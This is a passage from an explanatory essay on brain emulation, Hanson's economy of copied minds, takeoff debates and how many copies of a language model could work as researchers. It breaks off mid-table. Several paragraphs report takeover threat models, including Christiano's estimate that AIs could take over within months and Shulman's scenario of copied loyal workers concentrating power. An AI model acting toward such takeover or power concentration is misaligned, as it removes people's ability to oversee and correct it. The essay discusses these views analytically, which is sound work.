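In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The announcement, as quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave the accuracy of the 2024 brain model as 95%, which is the score from the screen of 106 cell types. The paper's overall figure was 91%.

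Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes more modest claims and describes the system in detail. The engineers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The software reads a handful of output neurons, including two for steering, one for forward speed and MN9 for feeding, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body. Separate controllers, which developers had trained to imitate the walking of real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. The engineers chose by hand how much a given neuron should affect, for example, the speed of a turn.

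The controllers therefore produce much of the behavior that viewers credit to the brain. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected to the word "upload" for this reason. The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model already able to walk can turn noise, or the output of another animal's brain, into fly-like behavior.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues showed that this can happen. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly's body walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network might do as well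 as Eon's fly brain. The Transmitter says Eon used reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for success, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. The criticism applies in both cases, because the skill of walking comes from outside the connectome. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

This doesn't invalidate the 2024 results, which came from the brain model alone and disappeared when the team shuffled the connections. But the same control is missing for the brain and body together. If a virtual fly with shuffled wiring also found the food and cleaned its antennae at the right moments, the fly's own wiring would be contributing very little to the behavior in the video.

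Other groups are working on the missing parts. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into the controller that moves the body, instead of using it to switch a separate controller on and off. In June 2026 Nature published *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the first adult fly map to join the brain to the nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. It shows that muscles respond mostly to sensors in the same part of the body, through short local loops. Shiu's model contains only the brain, so it lacks nearly all of these loops.

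### Why the worm is still difficult

A wiring map has not been enough to fully simulate even the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs from five different animals. A home computer can easily simulate a network of that size. Yet the OpenWorm project, which volunteers and scientists launched in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, can so far reproduce only basic movement. In a 2024 model called BAAIWorm, the simulated worm crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag, but the model includes only 136 of the neurons.

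Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so their exact electrical properties matter more, but researchers have measured those properties in only a few cells. The worm also relies heavily on neuropeptides, with 461 known peptide-receptor pairs, and no simulation includes them. In one experiment, biologists stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes the wiring suggests.

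Recordings of the worm's neural activity are also scarce. One team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. If the team's scaling trend holds, predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The fly and worm models differ partly because they are held to different standards. Shiu and colleagues asked which neurons affect a few reflexes, while the worm's modellers want to simulate an animal that moves, searches and learns. Neither animal has been faithfully emulated by the second standard. Still, researchers have failed to emulate the worm's 300 neurons in forty years, which suggests that the main obstacle is limited knowledge of how neurons behave, not computing power.

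### Mouse and human brains

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 technical report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain. The estimate depends mostly on how much biological detail matters. If simple spiking neurons are enough, the emulation would need 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron would take 10,000 times as many, and adding the cell's chemistry would multiply that by another 1,000. Most participants at a workshop for the roadmap guessed that the requirement lay somewhere in this range.

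Zanichelli and colleagues updated the figures in 2025. The table uses their web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Their full text gives a figure for the mouse at least fifty times lower than the summary's.

| Brain and level of detail | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Human, spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | 10 petabytes |
| Human, detailed electrical model (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
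| Human, with cell chemistry (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |
| Human (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 10¹⁹ | 1–3 petabytes |
| Mouse (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ | 1–2 terabytes |

A leading AI chip of 2025 had 288 gigabytes of memory. Four to seven such chips could store the mouse model, and roughly 3,500 to 10,000 could store the human one. AI companies own far larger clusters, so the hardware for a simple human-sized model more or less exists. The chips would still have to exchange spikes quickly enough, which is now a tighter limit than arithmetic. Researchers have already run simulations approaching that size as feasibility tests, but without a real person's wiring.

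Mapping the wiring is much harder. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to photograph a mouse brain and $7–21 billion to proofread the resulting map. AI may sharply cut the cost of proofreading. A recent system called PATHFINDER reportedly made proofreading 84 times more productive on high-quality images. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost about as much as photography.

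Even with a map, researchers would face the same problem as with the worm, on a far larger scale. They can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording the whole brain. They would have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning the rules for doing so in worms, flies and young fish, where scientists can measure both structure and activity.

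The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a mouse's brain will take another 10 to 15 years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "a few decades away". AI could shorten both timelines. But language models, which aren't copies of brains, already do a growing share of AI research, so emulation is unlikely to start an intelligence explosion.

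### Functionalism and the replacement of neurons

The fly experiments concern behaviour and neural activity, so they cannot show whether a perfect emulation would feel anything. Philosophers have debated that question since long before the first connectome was mapped.

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. On this view, pain is whatever state injury tends to cause and that makes a creature distressed and keen to get away. Putnam's main argument was that very different bodies seem to have states that do the same job. An octopus's nervous system is built unlike a mammal's, and if both animals can feel pain, then pain can't be one kind of event in mammalian tissue. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Putnam later gave up functionalism, but the argument remains influential. It has a gap,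 because octopuses and mammals are both made of living cells, so even if both feel pain, that is no evidence about whether silicon could.

In 2003 Bostrom assumed that consciousness is substrate-independent, but he added that his argument needed only the weaker claim that copying a human brain's computations in fine enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would be enough to produce experiences. The fly model falls short of this standard because it copies the number of synapses but gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

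Chalmers argues for the weaker claim with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so your behaviour doesn't change. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. If the silicon brain has no experiences, yours must have either vanished all at once or faded gradually. If they vanished all at once, a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. If they faded, at some stage you had only a dim experience of red while sincerely insisting that you saw bright red, even though your reasoning was otherwise sound. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that consciousness most likely stays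 throughout.

A second version of the thought experiment supports the same point. Surgeons build a silicon copy of part of your visual system and switch between it and the original. If the two produced different experiences, red things might turn blue and back, and you would never notice, because every signal to the rest of your brain would stay the same.

Both versions assume a chip that matches a neuron in every respect that affects other neurons. An integrate-and-fire unit like those in the fly model would not meet this standard. If one replaced an Usnea cell, it would transmit spikes but not peptides, and the fly's feeding would change. The argument therefore supports the claim that a perfect functional copy would be conscious, but gives no reason to think that a simpler approximation would be.

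### Searle, Thagard and Seth

In 1980 John Searle argued against the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. He imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and receive answers as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by following the same program. The usual reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese.

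Searle also considered a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, much as the fly model attempts to do for a smaller brain. He replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with each pipe standing for a connection between neurons. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause a mind. This argument relies heavily on intuition. A hundred billion cells exchanging chemicals don't look as though they understand anything either, and we accept that they do only because we know the results.

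The energy objection mentioned earlier comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard (2022). He notes that all real information processing uses energy, and the amount depends on the material. Brains evolved under tight energy limits, which shaped how they work, so a description that leaves out the material leaves out something important. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The 3,500 to 10,000 chips needed to hold a human-sized model would draw roughly 5 to 15 megawatts at full load. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $500–1,500 an hour, which is more than most people earn in that time. This is a serious problem for using emulated people as workers on today's hardware, but it shows only that the move to silicon would be expensive. The objection doesn't apply to AI in general, because a machine need not imitate neurons to do a brain's work, and language models already do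 many kinds of office work far more cheaply.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues against conscious machines in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Biological naturalism, a term Searle coined, is the view that consciousness depends on the properties of living things. Seth points out that a computer's program is separate from the machine that runs it, whereas a brain's activity constantly changes the brain's structure, so there may be no program in the brain to copy. He also argues that the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body to keep it alive, and that feelings arise from this task. On that account, even a complete simulation of a brain might not be conscious.

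Seth's 2026 essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* uses this to argue against the idea that chips could replace neurons. Some neurons appear to fire partly to clear waste from their own metabolism. A chip that exactly replaced such a neuron would also need a metabolism, and silicon is poorly suited to building one.

Functionalists have an answer to each point. If clearing waste affects how a neuron signals, a more detailed model can include the effect, and if it doesn't, the model can leave it out. Consciousness may have evolved as part of how brains regulate bodies, but what evolved for one purpose can often exist without it. Functionalists can answer the comparison with a storm as Chalmers does, by saying that a simulated computer is still a computer. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like calculation, and no experiment on flies or people can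 currently settle the question. Still, Seth's argument makes it less safe to assume that an emulation would be conscious just because it behaved like the original.

### What researchers need, and what uploaders need

An intelligence explosion needs only capability, so it could happen even if Searle and Seth are right. Seth also treats intelligence and consciousness as separate, and expects that machines could be intelligent without being conscious. For a company that wants more research done, what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation would work as well as what they call an emulation, as long as it could handle new problems.

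People who hope to live on as uploads need much more. The upload would have to be conscious, and if Seth is right, it might talk and plan as the person did without experiencing anything. It would also have to be a copy of that particular person. Carboncopies asks whether Eon's fly carried an individual's memories. Nobody knows, because no one tested what the female whose brain was mapped had learned before she died. The methods that produced her connectome destroy the brain they record. A person uploaded in the same way would leave no original to compare with the copy, and would be relying on the philosophers' arguments being right.

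## Hanson's economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that emulated workers would make the economy grow explosively, even if they never became cleverer than the people they were copied from. He argues that this growth would come from copying, because firms could add trained workers as fast as factories could build computers.

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) supposed that AI would prove extremely hard to design, and that scientists would learn to model small pieces of the brain before they understood the whole. They could then move a mind into a computer without knowing how it works, much as a programmer moves old software to a new machine. Hanson called such minds uploads, and later "ems", short for emulations. The fly and worm models suggest that human ems are a long way off, but most of Hanson's economic analysis applies to any worker that runs on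 a computer.

### Why wages would fall

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. The copy would start without her job, spouse or possessions, and would borrow money to buy its own computer. She might well agree if the copy could expect to repay the loan and still have a life worth living.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lawyers earn $100,000 a year and a copy can cover its computer, its loan and a few comforts for $10,000. The first copy has $90,000 to spare, so a second looks attractive too. As copies enter the market, the wage falls, and the copying stops only when the wage is close to $10,000. Most lawyers could refuse to take part without changing the outcome. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing lawyers, just enough that they can't conspire to keep wages up. A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one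 person.

Human populations can't respond to high wages this quickly, because a child takes decades to raise and train. For the last few centuries the economy has grown faster than the population, and people have become richer. With copying, the population could grow faster than the economy, and wealth per mind would then fall even as total wealth rose.

The floor under wages would also keep falling. If computer prices halve every two years and the cost of a copy falls with them, the $10,000 lawyer would cost about $300 after ten years, too little for a human to live on. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* describes pay that just covers rent on a tiny body, a few watts of power, spare parts and a network connection.

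People could still get richer as owners. Someone with shares in the firms that lend to uploads might lose all their wages but gain even more from their investments, and in 1994 Hanson advised his readers to diversify. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) considers investment income as an answer to the question of who would buy the economy's output once wages had collapsed. This answer works for people who own a reasonable share of the capital, but many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson suggested taxing uploads to compensate the losers, though he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

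### Copies that last an afternoon

If a copy costs little to make, its owner loses little by ending it. Hanson imagined ventures in which a copy would probably fail, run out of money and face "eviction" from its brain and body. Many people would call that death, but others might think it no worse than forgetting a party where they drank too much, because the original would lose only what had happened since the copying. Hanson expected the second attitude to spread, because minds that held it would take more of the profitable gambles and could then afford more copies.

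In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", as an ordinary part of work. An em with several errands might split off a spur for each one. The spur works for a few hours, reports back, and then either ends or retires to a much slower and cheaper speed. At the speed Hanson treats as typical, about a thousand times a human's, an eight-hour job would take 29 seconds.

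Spurs use less computing per hour of work because they don't need to rest. An em that works eight hours a day and spends the other sixteen sleeping or relaxing uses three hours of running time for every hour of work. A spur that starts out rested and stops after eight hours uses one. But its memories are lost when it stops, since Hanson doesn't expect early ems to be able to merge two copies into one mind. Spurs would therefore suit a job like checking a contract better than one the worker needs to learn from.

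Investors could also train a few ems intensively and copy only the best, so billions of workers might descend from a few dozen people. An Econlib review of the book (2016) accepts emulation for the sake of argument but finds that Hanson's reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". That criticism applies most to the book's detailed picture of em society, which depends on many separate guesses being right, and less to the wage argument, which requires only cheap copies and a few willing workers.

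### Labour that firms can buy

Economists often describe production with a formula called the Cobb-Douglas function. If labour receives two-thirds of income, roughly its share in rich countries, a simple version is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital such as factories and machines, and L is the number of workers. Let all three start at 1. If firms accumulate eight times as much capital but have the same workforce, output only doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If they can buy eight times as many workers as well, output rises eightfold.

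| Capital | Output with a fixed workforce | Output per unit of capital | Output if the workforce grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.06 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

If capital is worth three years' output and its owners reinvest 30% of output every year, capital grows by 10% in the first year and output by about 3.3%. With a fixed workforce, capital is worth twelve years' output by the time it has grown eightfold, so the same 30% increases it by only 2.5% and output grows by about 0.8%. If the owners can buy workers as part of their capital, and the whole stock stays worth three years' output, it can keep growing at 10%. Output then doubles about every seven years, even without inventions.

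Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used more cautious assumptions. Doubling every input in his model raises output by only about 70%, and technology improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. In simplified notation, his formula for steady growth is

growth = (g + s_L × n + s_C × c) ÷ (1 − s_K − s_C)

Here g is the improvement in general technology (1% a year), n is human population growth (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, if prices halve every two years). The weights measure how much human labour (s_L = 0.25), computers (s_C = 0.02) and all other capital (s_K = 0.50) contribute to output. The divisor is less than 1 because extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again.

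While people do the work, growth is (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and output doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace people, the 0.25 for labour is added to the 0.02 for computers. Growth becomes (1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ 0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

Almost all of that acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If prices stopped falling when machines took over, the same formula would give growth of 1% ÷ 0.23 = 4.3%, no faster than before. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25%. Copying matters in this cautious version mainly because it makes labour get cheaper as quickly as computers do. Thorstad's doubts about how long chips can keep improving therefore apply to Hanson's forecast, even though the forecast doesn't require any machine to be cleverer than a person.

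Hanson also varied the assumptions. If customers insist on human service in jobs that keep a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. In another version, technology improves with experience, so a bigger economy learns faster. Lowering labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without settling at a steady rate. A result this sensitive to labour's weight is a poor guide to dates, but it suggests that the cautious version may leave out the strongest effect.

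### Doubling times in history

Hanson bases his other forecast on past growth rates. In IEEE Spectrum, he describes three eras in which the human population or economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Hanson concluded that after a similar jump the economy would double every "week to a month". His figures imply slower growth, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

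If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, Hanson expected output to be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from trend. Output might then grow a million-fold in two more years. He thought machine workers could cause such a jump because human time is scarce in every industry, whereas an improvement to farming or mining affects only a few per cent of the economy.

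Two transitions are very little evidence, and the figures for early humans are rough. Hanson was less sure than the article sounds. He wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that his last draft had a more modest opening than the printed version, with "may" in place of the magazine's firm expectation.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then shared that blog, argued about where explosive growth would take place. Hanson expected it to spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single self-improving AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's revolution as "a gradual affair", which is fair about how it would spread but misleading about its pace.

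Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never pulled away from the rest of the industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

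Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed the same while human knowledge grew, so earlier progress was a poor guide to an AI that could redesign its own mind. In his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he compared such redesign to reinvesting interest. Constant effort gives y = mt, but effort that grows with its own results gives dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential e^(mt). He expected such a loop either to fizzle out or to "go FOOM", because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. One commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. That seems right, so Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff has to rest on his other evidence, such as how much more people can do than chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar.

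Yudkowsky didn't regard Hanson's em economy as an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He called it "just more of the same but faster". Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, thought that copying could concentrate power. The first successful project could scan loyal experts, copy thousands of skilled workers into millions with the same aims, and set them to improving emulation. Hanson answered that copies would quarrel as twins do, that rivals would learn the leader's secrets, and that the leader was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. A year's lead might still be decisive if it came late enough that output was doubling every month, since output would then grow about 4,000-fold in that year. Hanson expected the lead to arise earlier, while ems were still too expensive to sell.

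Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw language models. Hanson guessed in 2008 that copying the brain was the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century, and language models have made that look wrong. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter most, and thought a small group of programmers might teach an AI much of what it needed to learn. Companies instead trained their models on an enormous amount of human writing.

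Events have mostly supported Hanson's view of how progress spreads. Rival companies have repeatedly produced models of similar ability within months of one another, and software has improved in many steps. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic test of text prediction fell 700-fold by 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

Yudkowsky's view of the order of events looks better than Hanson's. AI is already speeding up work on AI, while the world economy grows at about its old rate. Hanson's mechanism works through machines taking over jobs of every kind, so we would have expected the two to move more closely together. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had long argued against Yudkowsky for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. He also thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, according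 to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) made the sceptic's case in September. It is still unclear whether one company will leave the others behind. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a takeoff lasting two years would support his core argument as well as one lasting a week, so several years of close competition beforehand don't refute him.

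### Tasks that resist automation

In Hanson's formula, plenty of one input can fairly easily make up for a shortage of another. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study economies where this substitution is hard. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs someone to perform surgery. As automated tasks become cheap, they account for a shrinking share of total spending, and growth comes to depend on the essential tasks that nobody has sped up.

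Suppose machines do 90% of tasks and people do the remaining 10%, with human output fixed at 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, total output is M^0.9, where M is the output of the machines. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a simple alternative is 1 ÷ (0.9/M + 0.1). (The numbers are again invented.)

| Machine output (M) | Total output, Cobb-Douglas | Total output, poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
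| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 63 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 9.9 |

In the last column, output can never pass 10. Displaced workers could move into the human tasks, which would raise the ceiling without removing it. Wages also go the opposite way from Hanson's forecast. When M is 100, the human tasks account for about 92% of all income, up from 10% at the start.

FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes the related criticism that forecasts of explosive growth rely on the Cobb-Douglas function and on models in which capital never has diminishing returns. Its author still expects an intelligence explosion and much faster technical progress, but with growth orders of magnitude below the boldest forecasts.

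Hanson has a good answer for ems. IEEE Spectrum compares the tasks in an economy to a landscape, where the highest ground is the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage, and mach 's abilities are a rising sea. Ems would be about as good as people at nearly everything, so the sea would flood most of a wide plateau at once, leaving no large group of human tasks to hold growth back. Today's AI is more uneven, better at writing software than at plumbing, so the objection applies to it more strongly. But even an all-em workforce would have to wait for concrete to set and power stations to be built.

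### Signs of an approaching economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence on this question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021. By "singularity" he meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth. He reasoned that if computers can easily replace workers, then as computing gets cheaper, capital's share of national income should climb towards 100%, information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock, and productivity should rise faster and faster. If computers replace workers only with difficulty, the economy should look more like the one that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe.

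Most of Nordhaus's tests on American data were negative. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that he put any takeoff many decades away. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe relatively stable growth and a stable labour share as the long-run pattern in industrial countries, and ask how AI might disrupt this pattern.

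World economic growth, the broadest indicator, is still around 3% a year. In his paper on machine intelligence, Hanson cites an extrapolation of past growth that gave about 2025 as the median date for the economy to start doubling every one or two years, which has not happened.

These indicators might give little warning, however, because they change only when machines are already doing much of the economy's work. In one of Hanson's examples, people's advantage over computers is three times as large at a job three-quarters of the way up the scale of difficulty as at one a quarter of the way up. With computer prices halving every two years and output per person growing by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years.

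## One trained model run as millions of workers

Hanson's copied lawyers are hypothetical, but AI companies copy trained language models every day by loading the same weights onto more chips. If such copies could do a whole job as well as a person, Hanson's argument about wages and growth would apply to them too. But an owner can run only as many copies as its chips can handle, and a million copies of one researcher may get much less done than a million different researchers.

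### One model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic's Claude models are too large for a single chip, so the company splits each copy across tens of chips or more. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and its engineers have to tune the software separately for each. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, explains what the company expects of these versions and how some of them went wrong for several weeks that summer.

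Anthropic aims to give users answers of the same quality whichever chips produce them, though the answers won't match word for word. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, usually from among the likelier ones, so even two runs on the same chip can give different answers. For versions on different chips to be equivalent, they have to produce nearly the same probabilities and use them to pick tokens in the same way.

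Three faults disrupted this in August 2025. In one, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. This fault had little to do with the type of chip. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using the company's coding tool had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear, so the answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word.

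The third fault shows how much small differences in arithmetic can matter. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, but the software that translates code for TPUs ran some steps with more precise 32-bit numbers. Token probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3008, for example, are equal in the 16-bit format but different in the 32-bit format. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could therefore identify different ones, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic's engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August they fixed what they took to be its cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, which could depend on which operations had run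 just before.

The weights were not at fault in any of these cases, and the engineers fixed the problems without retraining a model. So language models are portable, but only if someone maintains and checks the software for each kind of chip. The checking is difficult. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and complaints from users led the company to investigate. A company that put most of its copies to work on its own research would have fewer outside users to notice such a fault.

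### Learning that dies with the machine

Digital chips need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing to run a program identically on every unit. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) describes an alternative that gives up this uniformity. Analogue hardware could run on very little power if the learning process used each device's peculiarities instead of suppressing them, but the learned connection strengths would then suit only that device. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

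*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) explains why ordinary programs, by contrast, are "immortal". Every processor has a fixed list of basic operations, called its instruction set, and a program is a combination of these operations. Any chip that can carry them out can run the program, however its circuits work. In mortal computation, what the system has learned depends directly on the physics of the device, with no such list in between. Kleiner also argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one, since some animals are presumably conscious and nobody can program them. That argument is about experience, so it has no bearing on how much work a copied model can do.

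A mind can be copied only if what it has learned also works on other hardware. Even two chips from the same production line differ slightly, and if the learning works only on its original device, a perfect record of every connection strength is useless anywhere else. For copying, it is enough that the learning works on other chips of the same type, but an owner can run more copies of a model that works on several makers' chips, as Claude does.

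Mortal machines could still teach one another. A new device would train until its outputs matched the old one's, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". One teacher could train many pupils at once, so the delay needn't grow with their number, but the owner would have to pay to train each one. Like people, such workers might be very cheap to run but expensive to duplicate. Language models are expensive to run, but copying one costs little, which is why their numbers can grow so quickly.

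### What copies can share

In his 2012 survey, Sotala sorts the advantages of digital minds into better hardware, self-improvement, better co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it on. For comparison, he cites an estimate that raising an American child costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, often before the child can do any productive work.

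AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a similar list from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Five of the ten advantages come from hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, whereas a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals also travel faster in machines, which can have more computing elements, more storage and more reliable parts. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using an enormous number of them at once, so the ten-million-fold difference in speed doesn't mean that a machine would think that much faster than a person.

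The other half come from software. People can edit a digital mind, duplicate it, and add modules for subjects such as engineering, as evolution added one for vision. Bostrom also imagines a "copy clan" of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the disagreements that slow human organisations. A billion copies could synchronise their databases every hour, so each would know what the others had just learned.

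Language models already do something like this during training. A developer starts many copies with identical weights and gives each one different text, from which it computes how its weights should change. If three copies compute changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.05 to a particular weight, the software applies the average, +0.02, to all of them. Every copy then benefits from text that only one of them processed. Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits this way. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so conveying as much in text would take about 60 billion tokens.

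Averaging works because the copies start out identical, so each weight has the same role in all of them. Bostrom makes a related point about emulations of different people, which couldn't swap memories directly because their brains would store them differently. However, if a thousand copies start from the same point, averaging their changes produces a single step based on more information, which doesn't take the model as far as a thousand steps in a row.

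Once a model is in use, its developer normally leaves the weights unchanged, so the copies have to share what they learn through notes, code and records of experiments. They can read these much faster than people can, but one copy's discovery doesn't become part of the others' skill unless the developer trains the model on it.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large a research workforce one company could run if AI reached the level of an expert researcher. They divide the number of tokens that the company can generate in a day by the number that a model uses on one day's worth of a researcher's work:

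10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The first number is roughly OpenAI's capacity. The second is the average output of models that attempted a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for the second number being too high or too low by about a factor of ten, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

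The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Denain, Ho and Sevilla. They estimated the daily supply of tokens in two ways. First, OpenAI appeared to have the equivalent of 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that yields between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. Second, four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each make 16 trillion tokens, and business customers might add a quarter of that. Their combined median is 19 trillion, nearly twice the round figure Chan and colleagues use.

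It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day's work:

| How to count a day's work | Tokens per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
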